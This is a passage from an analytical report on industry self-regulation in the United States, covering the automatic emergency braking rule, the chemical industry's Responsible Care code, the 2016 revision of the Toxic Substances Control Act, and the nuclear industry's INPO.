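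| Pedestrians | No requirement | Detect them in daylight and darkness, and brake at up to 45 mph |
| Date for most vehicles | September 2022 | September 2029 |
| Legal force | None | Binding on every manufacturer |

A car passes the 2016 test if it slows from 25 mph to 15 mph before hitting something, which cuts the energy of the crash by about two-thirds. The federal standard requires the car to avoid the collision entirely. This is much harder at high speeds because stopping distance grows with the square of speed. With hard braking, a car needs about 26 feet to stop from 25 mph and about 160 feet from 62 mph. The system therefore has to recognize a stopped car from about six times as far away, and reacting to distant objects makes it more likely to brake for something harmless, which can cause a rear-end crash.

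NHTSA estimated that the standard would save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year beyond what the voluntary systems already achieve. Under their promise, carmakers put a simpler system in nearly every new car seven years before the standard was due to take effect, but the promise did not cover darkness, pedestrians or highway speeds. Nobody can say whether NHTSA would have written a binding rule sooner without the promise.

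### The lawsuit and the proposed delay

The carmakers' main trade association is now the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, whose members include every major American carmaker except Tesla. In June 2024 it asked NHTSA to reconsider the automatic emergency braking standard. Toyota, Volkswagen and a small sports-car maker filed separate petitions. That November, in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), NHTSA granted parts of the requests but left the main requirements in place. The Alliance's president, John Bozzella, called this "a disastrous decision" that would make cars more expensive and frustrate drivers without improving safety much. He had earlier called the 62 mph requirement "practically impossible" (Noble, *Auto lobby sues Biden administration over automatic emergency braking rule*).

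On January 17, 2025, three days before President Trump took office, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation asked the federal appeals court in Washington to strike down the standard. Its *Automakers Seek Repeal of Biden Department of Transportation’s Flawed Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025) called automatic braking "a game-changing safety technology developed by automakers" and cited the voluntary commitment. Nash found that other industries used their codes in the same defensive way. In February the new administration asked the court to pause the case while it reviewed the standard. Nobody objected, and the case was still on hold in April 2026.

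On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed giving most carmakers two more years, until September 2031, to meet its automatic emergency braking rule, and small manufacturers until September 2032. The agency's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* attributes the delay to technology that "has not progressed as much as expected". In preliminary tests, 2025 models could not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in low light.

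Those tests lend the Alliance some support, more than carmakers had in 1964 when they called exhaust controls impossible for 1966 models. But they show only what companies sold four years before the deadline, when no rule yet required anything better. A company that expects a delay also has less reason to hurry. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety objected to the proposal in its *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026). Perez (2026) reports in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* that the group called the delay unnecessary and found it "particularly confounding" because the same department is speeding up approval of driverless cars, which depend on automatic braking.

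The 2029 deadline remains in force until NHTSA adopts a final rule, although the press release's headline describes the extension as done. The public has 60 days to comment. NHTSA has also asked for data on whether the standard is practicable and how often cars brake by mistake, so it could still change the requirements as well as the date. If it loosens them enough, the Alliance may get most of what it sued for through rulemaking. Any such change would need the reasoned explanation that the Supreme Court required in *State Farm*, and safety groups could challenge it in court, as the insurers did in that case.

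## Chemicals: the Responsible Care code and what it changed

In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the trade association of American chemical makers, required every member to adopt a code called Responsible Care, which covered pollution, accidents, workers' health, transport and relations with neighbors. The code was much broader and harder to check than the carmakers' 2016 promise on automatic braking, which anyone could verify by counting the cars that had the system. Researchers could still test some of the code's effects, because the federal government has collected yearly reports of toxic releases from the larger American plants since 1987, whoever owns them.

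### After Bhopal

On December 3, 1984, a toxic gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. It remains the deadliest industrial accident on record, according to Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008). Insurers soon became wary of any business that handled chemicals, even harmless ones. Union Carbide's chairman, Warren Anderson, said, "This is not a Carbide issue. This is an industry issue." He had an obvious interest in saying so, but polls supported his claim.

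Between 1980 and 1990, the share of the public with a favorable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 percent, and the share with an unfavorable opinion rose from 40 to 58 percent. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) cites industry polls in which only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one chemical company from another. A company that spent heavily on safety therefore got little public credit for it. Jean Bélanger, who led the Canadian producers' association, complained that when a paint or plating company made a mistake, "we will all be tarred by the same brush" (quoted in Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop's 2004 study of the Canadian program).

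A handful of sulfuric acid makers founded the American association in 1872, mainly to protect themselves from harmful regulation. By the 1990s its roughly 180 members made most of the industry's output. Members ratified Responsible Care in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership. If the code had been optional, each firm could have left the expense to the others, which is the free riding that Olson described. Members valued the association's lobbying, public relations and technical advice, and now they had to accept the code to keep these services. But a firm that quit would still benefit from much of the lobbying, as Nash points out.

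### Six codes and no expulsions

Responsible Care consisted of ten general principles and six codes, with more than a hundred management practices between them. The codes covered community awareness and emergency response, pollution prevention, process safety, employee health and safety, distribution, and product stewardship, which meant looking after a product after it left the plant.

The codes described what firms should do but did not set the results they had to achieve. The pollution code, for example, called for "ongoing reduction" of wastes and releases but set no amount. A company could comply by redesigning a production process or, as King and Lenox observe, by using less paper in its offices.

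Each firm graded its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the report and sent it to the association. No outsider checked it. The association's stated policy was to expel any company that persistently ignored the code, but by 2000 it had expelled none. One board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law partly explains the leniency, since it restricts how far competitors can punish one another.

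The program's defenders thought firms would improve without punishment. Chief executives whose companies lagged would be embarrassed in front of their peers. The association also held thousands of meetings a year, where engineers from the better companies could show the others what worked. Managers might also come to care about things they had once ignored, such as what a customer did with a chemical after buying it.

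In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group, a consumer organization, called 192 plants owned by members and asked nine questions about policies that the code required them to make public. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) reports that 58 percent responded, and only 17 percent of those, about 19 plants, answered every question. When the group repeated the survey in 1998, only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to share the information.

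### Whether members polluted less

King and Lenox collected data on 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, mainly from the Toxics Release Inventory, the federal record of plants' toxic emissions. Because the inventory covers chemicals as different in toxicity as chlorine gas and food coloring, they gave more weight to chemicals that companies must report to the authorities after smaller spills. The reporting threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol.

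They then calculated how much a plant of a given size would normally emit in each narrow branch of the industry, and scored each plant by the gap between this figure and its actual emissions. This let them compare a large fertilizer works with a small dye maker. They averaged the scores across each firm's plants to see how well each firm managed its plants.

Emissions fell by nearly half across the whole industry over the decade, but members of the association improved their scores more slowly than non-members. Improvement accelerated after 1990, when the code took effect, but almost all of that acceleration came from non-members, and members improved no faster than before. King and Lenox suggest that the code may have helped non-members more, perhaps because it drew activists' and regulators' attention to them.

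The evidence that members did worse is weaker than the evidence that they did no better. When King and Lenox compared each firm with itself over time, which removes the effect of lasting differences the data failed to capture, the gap was no longer statistically significant. However, that test could detect an effect only from the few companies that joined or left between 1990 and 1996. Members may also have looked worse at the start because they reported their emissions more carefully.

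The size estimates are another weak point. For the earlier years, King and Lenox estimated the size of many plants from a production index that the plants reported themselves. According to Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, a plant whose output had fallen by 20 percent might report 0.8, 8 or 80.

### Joining for cover, and shirking once inside

King and Lenox offered two explanations, which economists first applied to insurance. Both start from the fact that outsiders could not easily see how a chemical company behaved. Membership then worked a little like insurance, because after an accident or in a lawsuit a company could point to the code as evidence that it followed accepted practice.

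The first explanation is adverse selection, in which poor performers join a code because membership hides how they perform. A company with dirty plants has the most to gain from this, and if nobody checks what it does after joining, it gives up little by joining. The second is moral hazard. After a company joins and the pressure on it eases, it has less reason to spend money on cleaning up. It can adopt the code on paper and skip the expensive parts.

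In 1990, members emitted more than their size and branch of the industry predicted, and they worked in dirtier branches. This fits adverse selection, but most had probably joined the association before the code existed, so they can't have joined to hide behind it. Companies that joined later were no dirtier than existing members, and clean companies did not leave. A simpler explanation is that the large, long-established chemical makers that ran the association also ran dirtier plants. Shirking is a better fit for the members' slow improvement, but the evidence for that is weaker than the evidence for their higher emissions.

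*The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox 2003) also describes firms for which the system worked as intended. Large companies that made mostly chemicals, such as Dow and DuPont, had so much at stake in the industry's reputation that they kept up the effort even though others shirked. Olson called this pattern the exploitation of the great by the small. Some small, clean companies stayed out, and joining might have hurt their reputation, since some Wall Street analysts considered members too conservative.

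### Allowing for who joined

Firms chose whether to join Responsible Care, so simply comparing members with non-members can misstate the code's effect. The comparison will understate the effect if companies that found it hard to cut pollution joined to get help, and overstate it if companies that were about to clean up anyway joined for the publicity.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used instrumental variables to separate the effect of membership from the effect of a firm's own plans. An instrumental variable makes a firm more likely to join but has no effect of its own on pollution at the plant under study. Their example is Dow. Suppose local rules force it to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining then costs Dow less, because it already has to do part of the work. If it joins, the code also covers its plant in Louisiana, where local conditions haven't changed, so that plant comes under the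 code for a reason unrelated to its own pollution. With enough cases like this, researchers can estimate the effect of membership from these outside pressures alone.

The method is valid only if the pressure on a firm to join comes from outside the plant being studied. If Dow's engineers learned something in New Jersey and used it in Louisiana, the estimate would be wrong. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger did not find this problem in their statistical checks, but such checks can't rule it out. For firms with a single plant, they used other variables, such as whether the firm had belonged to the association before the code existed. That variable is easier to doubt, because companies that joined the association in the 1980s may also have run different kinds of plants.

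Their final results, published in 2013, covered 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001. Members' plants released 15.9 percent more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable non-member plants. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4 percent a year, so the difference equals roughly four years of progress.

An earlier draft, with 2,735 plants, found no significant average effect on pollution per employee. Its estimate ranged from a 2 percent reduction to a 12 percent increase. The harm is therefore uncertain and might be zero, but in both versions any benefit is very small at most.

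### Fewer accidents

The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, found a better result for safety in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* They counted 304 accidents at 2,963 chemical plants between 1988 and 2001 that killed at least one worker or put at least three in the hospital. They estimated that the code reduced such accidents at members' plants by 69 percent, or about 3 a year for every 100 plants. The estimated reduction was 86 percent for accidents linked to process failures or to violations in areas the code covered.

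Members' plants had more accidents than other plants, not fewer, so the estimate depends on how many they would have had without the code.

| Plants | Accidents per 100 plants a year |
|---|---|
| Non-members, recorded | 1.12 |
| Members, recorded | 1.59 |
| Members, estimated with the code | 1.32 |
| Members, estimated without the code | 4.31 |

The last figure is nearly four times the non-members' rate. It implies that the code prevented some 237 accidents over the whole period, when the entire industry had only 304. It is also significant only at the 10 percent level, a looser standard than the usual 5 percent. A second method, which matched members' plants with similar non-members' plants, gave a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, less than a quarter as large. Even that reduction would save about $180 million a year in property damage. The code plausibly reduced accidents, but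 probably by less than 69 percent.

The study's instrumental variable was the share of a firm's toxic releases that the law classes as hazardous air pollutants. Federal rules already required firms with a high share to install controls, so the code's pollution requirements added little to their costs, and these firms were more likely to be members. The controls, such as burning off fumes before they leave a chimney, do little to prevent accidents such as falls or bursting vessels.

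Finger and Gamper-Rabindran attribute the contrast between accidents and pollution to companies' incentives. Accidents bring lawsuits and higher insurance premiums, so companies gain by preventing them. Prevention depends largely on management attention, which the code directed toward safety by making chief executives sign the annual reports and answer to their peers at regional meetings. Workers also want safe plants for their own sake. Cutting pollution often requires expensive new equipment, and the law did not limit some of the chemicals on the federal list, so a company might gain nothing from releasing less of them. On this view, the code worked where companies benefited from keeping their promises. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran conclude that such codes can complement regulation but cannot replace it.

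The improvement in safety may not have lasted. Li and colleagues applied a similar method to the years from 1995 to 2010 and found no significant reduction in accidents among members. They suggest that the benefit was limited to the early years, or that the rest of the industry caught up.

### Outside auditors

In 1996 the association began to let members review each other's management, but the reviewers did not look for breaches of the law or measure emissions. By 2002 the code was losing its purpose. Government rules covered 75 percent of its activities, up from 13 percent in 1988, according to *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013). Some companies had started to distance themselves from the code.

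The association, by then renamed the American Chemistry Council, redesigned the program and added third-party certification. From 2005, independent auditors had to check compliance at every member's headquarters and some of its plants. Members had until the end of 2007 to finish the first round of audits and must renew the certificate every three years.

Economists compared how members' plants changed once certification began with how chemical plants outside the program changed over the same years. Anything that affected the whole industry, such as a new federal rule or a recession, should show up in both groups and cancel out.

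The final version of Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) found no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no discernible effect on the number or severity of accidents at 1,136 plants over the same period.

The accident result is the less conclusive of the two. An earlier draft counted 150 serious accidents in sixteen years, so only a large improvement would have stood out. There may also have been little left to gain on safety, since plants outside the program had the same reasons to avoid accidents.

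The emissions result is harder to put down to bad luck, and the design of the audits may explain it. Auditors certified that a company had a system for setting and tracking environmental goals. Companies did not have to reach any particular level of emissions, so a firm with modest goals and good paperwork could pass.

Certification also met only part of King and Lenox's recommendation. They had argued that a code needs informed outsiders who can punish as well as inspect, as in the nuclear power industry, where a federal regulator stood behind the operators' own institute. Responsible Care's auditors were informed outsiders, but they could only withhold a certificate. Only the association could expel a member, and Li and colleagues wrote in 2014 that it had never done so for failure to comply.

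Some evidence suggests that expelling rule-breakers helps keep polluting firms from joining a code. In 2003, Lenox and Nash compared the codes of four trade associations, using data on more than 4,000 firms in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. At least one code attracted the more polluting firms, and another attracted the cleaner ones. Lenox reports that the associations that avoided attracting polluters had a history of expelling members who broke the rules. With only four codes, the difference could have other causes, and Lenox calls the link speculation. The evidence is also about which firms join, and a code that attracts clean firms does not necessarily make them cleaner.

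King has become more hopeful about the program since his study with Lenox. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he cites a federal report that credits their research with helping Responsible Care achieve its promise. The research may well have pushed the association toward outside audits, but later studies of those audits do not show that they reduced pollution or accidents.

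### What the industry gained

Barnett and King used share prices to investigate why companies kept up a code that seemed to do so little about pollution. They followed the shares of 735 companies with chemical operations for five days after each of 92 accidents in the chemical and refining industries between 1980 and 2000. Their aim was to estimate how much an accident at one company cost the others, apart from ordinary market movements.

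Before Bhopal, an average accident lowered the share prices of other companies in the same line of business by about 0.3 percent. Between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, the drop was about 1.1 percent, close to the 1.4 percent that the company at fault typically lost over the whole period. Once the code was in place, the loss to other companies was negligible.

To check whether investors were simply forgetting Bhopal, Barnett and King added the time since the disaster to their calculations, and it explained nothing further. They also found that other companies lost less when the company at fault belonged to the program, and that companies outside the program benefited just as much as members did. Fading memory alone would not produce that pattern so neatly, though share prices move for many reasons and the accidents accounted for a tiny part of the variation.

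Barnett and King think the program worked by keeping the public informed. Member companies ran thousands of plant tours, the association spent millions on advertising, and large firms helped small ones respond to accidents. A city manager who had toured an Exxon plant said he no longer had his old fears, although he did not expect the industry to be safe all the time. This openness is valuable to people who live near a plant, but it also means the industry could recover its reputation without reducing its toxic releases any faster. King and Lenox had warned that a trade association can protect its members "by working to influence perception rather than the problem itself".

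The association replies that its members keep improving and that outsiders now confirm it. The American Chemistry Council's *Driving Safety & Sustainability for the Chemical Industry* tells readers, "Don't just take our word for it", and points to the required audits. According to 3E's *The American Chemistry Council Reports Banner Year for Responsible Care Program*, more than 150 companies took part in 2023, and the association reported lower emissions of some kinds and fewer worker injuries and illnesses. These figures may be accurate, but they compare members with their own past. Emissions were also falling at companies that never joined, so the figures can't show how much of the improvement came from the code.

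## Chemicals: the industry's part in the Toxic Substances Control Act

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 governed which chemicals companies could sell, while Responsible Care dealt with how they ran their businesses. The act was so weak that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rarely managed to restrict anything under it. The industry's trade association accepted the law for three decades, then helped Congress rewrite it. The new version, passed in 2016, gave the EPA more power over chemicals and the states less.

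### Evidence first, tests later

When the 1976 act took effect, about 62,000 chemicals were already on the market, and they stayed there untested. A company with a new chemical had to notify EPA 90 days before making it but did not have to test it first. Senator Tom Udall, a New Mexico Democrat, said about 750 new chemicals a year had gone on sale "without any real review", according to the Congressional Record's *TSCA Modernization Act of 2015* (2016).

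EPA could require tests only after showing that a chemical might be dangerous and completing a long rulemaking, even though tests are the main way to find out whether a chemical is dangerous. The act also required companies to report evidence of serious risks, so a company that ran no tests had less to report.

Restricting a chemical was harder still. EPA had to show that the risk was unreasonable after weighing the costs of a rule, choose the "least burdensome" restriction that would be enough, and back its decision with "substantial evidence" if anyone sued.

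Asbestos, which causes lung cancer and other fatal diseases, was the main test of this wording. EPA worked for ten years on a ban covering nearly all asbestos products and issued it in 1989. In 1991, the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, struck down most of the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*. The judges held that EPA had not properly weighed milder options before choosing a ban, and had not looked hard enough at the dangers of substitutes. The criticism about substitutes was reasonable, since a worse brake lining can also kill people. But the criticism about milder options meant that EPA had to work out the costs and benefits of each milder rule before it could adopt a strict one. EPA completed no other ban on an existing chemical under that part of the act until Congress changed it.

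All these hurdles helped manufacturers, but that does not prove that their association was responsible for them. Members of Congress had their own reasons to regulate a large industry lightly. The association's aims are easier to document for the period when it wanted the law changed.

### Why the association changed its position

In 2009 the association, by then called the American Chemistry Council (ACC), published principles for a new law. Under these principles, EPA would prioritize chemicals, and companies would supply more information.

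The weak federal law had begun to cause the industry trouble. States were writing their own restrictions, and Senator Barbara Boxer, a California Democrat, counted about a dozen with strong programs. In 2013 Walmart and Target also announced policies pressing suppliers to disclose or remove certain chemicals. When campaigners attacked a product, the industry could not point to a credible federal finding that the product was safe, and the public had thought poorly of chemical companies since Bhopal.

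SEJ's *California And Other States Fight Changes in Toxic Chemicals Law* reports that, in return for a stronger regulator, the industry insisted on limits to the states' power to add their own rules. At a Senate hearing on an early version of the bill, a lawyer for California's attorney general warned of "potentially crippling effects" on the state's consumer protection laws.

James Inhofe, the Oklahoma Republican who chaired the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee, called stronger health provisions "the necessary tradeoff for greater regulatory certainty" in the committee's *Legislative Hearing on the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st* (2015). He did not want American industry to face "50 different rulebooks", and he pointed out that a national law would protect people in every state, including the many without their own programs.

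The case for a single set of rules is stronger for chemicals than it was for smoking, where cigarette makers had used statewide laws to block city rules. A smoking ban affects one building, but a maker of paint stripper would have to change its formula or labels for each state if state rules differed. However, states had written their own rules because EPA had failed to act. If a new law stopped states from regulating chemicals and EPA failed again, no one would be left to do it.

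### A file with the association's name on it

Senator Frank Lautenberg, a New Jersey Democrat, had repeatedly introduced bills to strengthen the law, but none had passed. In May 2013 he and David Vitter, a Louisiana Republican, agreed on a compromise. Lautenberg died less than two weeks later, and Udall took over his work on the bill. Boxer, then chair of the environment committee, stopped the bill because it would have barred states from acting on a chemical as soon as EPA announced a review.

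Udall and Vitter introduced a new version in 2015. On March 16, two days before the hearing, the Hearst newspapers published an article by David McCumber, which the Congressional Record (2016) reprints. McCumber had checked the properties of a Microsoft Word draft that Udall's office had circulated and found the American Chemistry Council in the "company" field. A member of the Senate's computer staff told Boxer's office that a user at the association had created the document.

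Udall's communications director said the draft came from the senator's office, which had shared it with many groups, and that somebody at the association had probably saved it and sent it back. An association spokeswoman said anyone could have put the name there. Asked whether she was denying that the association wrote the document, she answered, "I have no idea", and said there was no way to tell. In *Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Bill* (Udall, 2016), the senator called the implication that industry had drafted the bill "false". He said environmental groups, trial lawyers, state officials and EPA had also commented on drafts over three years. He quoted a New York Times reporter who had looked into the claim and found that environmentalists had submitted drafts too.

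Word normally records whoever creates a file as its author and lists later editors separately, so saving Udall's draft would probably not have changed the author's name, but pasting the text into a new file would have. The file data therefore suggest that someone at the association made this copy, but they can't show who wrote the text. Boxer's stronger point was that Udall's office had circulated the file as the current draft, not as a set of industry comments.

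Vitter, the bill's sponsor, gave better evidence of the association's role in the final debate, when he thanked its president, Cal Dooley, and five of its staff by name among the outside experts who had helped. The Nation's *Did the Chemical Industry Write Its Own Oversight Legislation?* reports that Udall had raised "tens of thousands" of dollars from chemical interests and that the association had run a television advertisement for him. The association's role looks much like lobbying as Hall and Deardorff describe it, in which a group supplies help to legislators who already want a bill. Udall had taken up Lautenberg's cause, and the association had the staff to work on it for years.

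### The bargain of 2016

Boxer told the March 2015 hearing that more than 450 organizations opposed the bill. They included nurses' and breast cancer groups, the United Steelworkers and the attorneys general of eight states. Nine Democrats and nine Republicans sponsored the bill, and trade associations supported it. The Environmental Defense Fund (EDF) broke with most environmental groups and worked with the sponsors. Tom McGarity, a law professor at the University of Texas, thought the bill was worse than the 1976 act because it removed state protections and kept the same test for judges to apply when a company sued.

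Boxer and several other Democrats kept negotiating, and by December 2015 she was calling the bill "vastly improved" (Boxer 2015, in *Toxic Substances Control Act*). The House passed the final text, the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act, by 403 votes to 12, and the Senate approved it by voice vote on June 7, 2016.

| | 1976 act | 2016 act |
|---|---|---|
| Chemicals already on sale | Review is optional | EPA must review them, worst first, with deadlines |
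| Test data | EPA must show potential risk and write a rule | EPA can order tests, and the manufacturer pays |
| Deciding whether a risk is unreasonable | Costs count | Only health and the environment count |
| Choosing a restriction | The "least burdensome" one | Costs still count, but that phrase is gone |
| New chemicals | Sale can go ahead unless EPA objects | EPA must reach a finding on safety first |
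| Trade secrets | Companies can claim them freely | Companies must justify them, and most expire after ten years |
| Money | Little from industry | Fees of up to $25 million a year |

In return, states lose power over a chemical in stages as EPA reviews it. A state can restrict the chemical freely until EPA sets the scope of its review, which can be up to a year and a half after EPA announces that it is considering the chemical. The state then can't impose new restrictions until the review ends or EPA misses its deadline. A final federal rule, or a finding that the chemical is safe, blocks state restrictions on the same uses and risks. States can apply for waivers. Restrictions from before April 22, 2016 stay in force, and the first ten chemicals that EPA took up were exempt from the pause during review. EDF (2016) credits a group of senators with easing the conditions a state must meet to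 act during a review.

Boxer said she would have preferred a federal floor with no limit on stricter state rules. But she voted for the text as "better than current law", and warned that an underfunded EPA would do nothing. The industry gained most where an EPA safety finding blocks state rules, because a lenient EPA can then protect a product nationwide.

### Two rules in the Fifth Circuit

EPA issued its first two major rules under the 2016 act in 2024, and both were challenged in the court that had struck down the asbestos ban in 1991. One rule prohibited 40 of the 53 uses of methylene chloride, a solvent used in paint strippers, and put strict controls on the rest (Jones, 2026, *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule*). According to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Mull Impact of EPA's Worker Safety Issue in Solvent Rule* (2025), the challenge to that rule was the first case to test the kind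 of rule the act requires, and the ACC was one of the parties. By the time the case was argued, EPA had new leadership, which told the court it would no longer defend two of the legal positions behind the rule.

On September 15, 2026, the court struck down the rule and the finding of unreasonable risk behind it. Bergeson, Engler and Schmit (2026), who advise chemical companies, stress in *The East Fork Decision* that the judges held EPA to "substantial evidence", a stricter test than most agencies face. McGarity had wanted Congress to change this test. But the court also found that EPA had not used the best available science, so the wording of the test may not have decided the case. Because the decision removed both the rule and the finding, it also appears to have lifted the bar on state rules for this solvent until EPA acts again.

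The asbestos case had the opposite result. In March 2024, EPA banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only type of asbestos still imported. The ACC and three state chemical associations argued that the ban went too far and asked the court to remove the parts that covered chlorine makers and chemical plants. A union and several public health groups argued that it did not go far enough. On November 19, 2026, the court dismissed every challenge because no challenger had shown the kind of injury that gives a right to sue (Engelhardt, 2026, *Texas Chemistry Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*). The rule is the first asbestos ban under the act to survive an appeal (Gelman, 2026, *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*), but the judges never considered whether it was sound.

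### New amendments, fees and familiar officials

Since 2016 the industry has complained mainly about reviews of new chemicals, which often run late. In January 2026 House Republicans released a draft bill that would speed up these reviews and change EPA's powers over testing and existing chemicals. The witnesses at the hearing included a vice president of the ACC and Dimitri Karakitsos, a law firm partner who had worked on the 2016 act as a Senate committee lawyer. A narrower Senate draft followed in February. It would sort new chemicals into tiers for review and extend the fees for 20 years, according to Bloomberg Law's *Senate Releases Draft Bill Overhauling EPA New Chemicals Program* (2026) and E&E News' *Capito releases draft TSCA reform bill*.

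Gary Palmer, the Alabama Republican who led the House hearing, made a safety argument for faster reviews, saying that slow ones delay the switch to safer alternatives. That is true whenever the new chemical is safer. The problem is how the drafts define risk. The Senate version would let EPA regulate a risk only if harm was "more likely than not", according to Hill Heat's *The Toxic Substances Control Act Fee Reauthorization and Improvement Act of 2026* (2026). Under that kind of rule, EPA might have to approve a chemical with a 40 percent chance of causing cancer in the workers who handle it. New chemicals also tend to have the least data, so EPA would again have to prove a risk before anyone had studied it. Environmental groups called the Senate draft "worse than we could have imagined", and senators of both parties said it needed work.

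Congress put the amendments off, but it had to act on the fees that pay for about a quarter of EPA's new-chemicals program, which were due to expire on September 30, 2026. *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (Bergeson, 2026) reports that a stopgap spending law extended them only to December 11. Companies pay the fees for reviews they need and want done quickly, so the industry has its own reasons to support them. But each short extension gives the industry's allies another chance to attach conditions. Attaching them became harder in November, when Democrats won both houses of Congress, a result that *The “Blue Tsunami” Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters* (Aidala, 2026) calls a sea change.

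EPA can also make substantial changes without Congress. Nancy Beck moved from the ACC to a senior post in EPA's chemicals office in 2017 and returned to that office in 2025. Lynn Dekleva, who had worked for DuPont and the ACC, also took a senior post there in 2025. Few people know both the chemistry and the statute, and elected presidents are entitled to appoint officials who share their views. But both appointees had worked for an association with a direct stake in the decisions they now helped to make.

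Latham & Watkins' *Toxic Substances Control Act in Transition* (2026) describes an EPA proposal that would let the agency leave out of a review any uses and exposures it thinks unlikely to pose an unreasonable risk. This would save staff time, but a worker may face several small exposures that add up. Manufacturers might also gain less than they expect, because states would remain free to restrict uses that EPA leaves out. Former association staff may have shaped this policy, but an administration that wanted fewer rules would probably have hired people like them and proposed something similar.

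### Weighing it as capture

Carpenter and Moss's test starts from a view of the public interest. Here, a reasonable view is that the government should be able to find out whether a common chemical is dangerous and restrict it if it is. The 1976 act failed by that standard. Manufacturers benefited from its failure for forty years, but it is unclear to what extent they caused it.

There is good evidence of what the industry wanted from the 2016 act, and that it worked hard to get it. The association sought limits on state regulation and got them, though they were weaker than those in the 2013 bill. The public gained testing orders, compulsory reviews and a ban on asbestos that has so far survived. Even Boxer, the bill's most determined opponent, thought the result better than the old law. If she was right, this was not strong capture. Showing weak capture would require evidence that Congress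 could have passed the same powers without the limits on states. That seems unlikely, because Lautenberg's earlier bills had all failed and Republicans would not vote for a partisan one.

The harm from limiting state regulation is harder to see than the benefits. Legislators may have dropped plans for a bill because EPA had started a review, and a bill that is never introduced leaves no record. So far EPA has finished few rules, so the federal law has displaced few state ones, but it has also protected fewer people than the bargain was supposed to. The 2026 drafts would change the terms again. If the federal standard were weakened but still blocked state rules, the public would lose some of what it gained in 2016, while the industry would keep its gains.

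## Nuclear power, offshore drilling and stockbroking: when an industry body can punish

The American chemical makers' association could expel members that ignored its safety code, but by 2014 it had never done so. Two other American industry bodies do punish their members. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) grades every nuclear plant, and in 1988 several executives of one utility lost their jobs because of its criticism. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) fines stockbrokers and can put them out of business. Offshore oil companies could have copied INPO after the Deepwater Horizon spill of 2010, but they set up a much weaker body inside their own trade association.

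### Reactor owners as hostages of each other

In March 1979 the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, partly melted. According to GAO, the audit office of Congress, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) already licensed and inspected plants and could fine their owners. A presidential inquiry concluded that strict federal rules would not be enough and that the industry must also "set and police its own standards of excellence". The utilities founded INPO that December. Its first leaders later told the NRC that the utilities had seen the need for such a body within weeks of the accident.

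Joseph Rees named his study of the industry, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), after the way the owners came to see themselves. Before the accident, each utility behaved like an "island unto itself". Afterwards, they treated badly run plants as a threat to all of them, because another accident could turn the public against nuclear power altogether. *Changing Business as Usual*, the chapter on industry reform in the Oil Spill Commission's January 2011 report on Deepwater Horizon, draws on Rees and describes in detail how INPO worked at the time.

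The owners also shared a financial risk. The Price-Anderson Act, a federal law, requires all reactor owners to contribute if an accident at one plant costs more than that plant's own insurance covers. The nuclear blogger Devanney, who thinks far more of INPO than of the NRC, argues that this "suicide pact" is why the industry acted so fast. It probably helped, but the law had contained the arrangement since 1975, and the industry founded INPO only after a reactor melted. Sharing information was also easier for utilities than for most firms, because in 1979 most utilities were regional monopolies that did not compete for customers.

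INPO is not independent of the industry. According to the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, INPO's board consisted of 12 chief executives and 2 presidents from member utilities. But INPO leaves lobbying to a separate trade association. Utilities help develop its standards, and then "INPO decides", according to a presentation published by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

### Inspections, grades and insurance

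As of 2010, INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years, with teams of about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies' plants for that one visit. They spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site and a week or more on the report. They watched the plant's staff do simulator exercises. INPO avoided checklists, which it thought would encourage plants to tick boxes. Unlike a government agency, it could match the industry's salaries. Its budget of $99 million came to about $950,000 for each of the 104 reactors.

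INPO graded each site from 1, the best, to 5. Every year its president gathered the 26 utility chief executives in a private room and showed them all the grades. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* describes the session as a ranking of plants from best to worst. About 40 percent of sites got a 1, and 10 to 15 percent got a 3 or 4. A chief executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain why on the spot. A 5 meant a shutdown, and no site had received a 5 since the late 1980s. One chief executive said this got "the whole top level of the utility industry focused on the poor performer". The other chief executives might then lend staff to help the plant improve.

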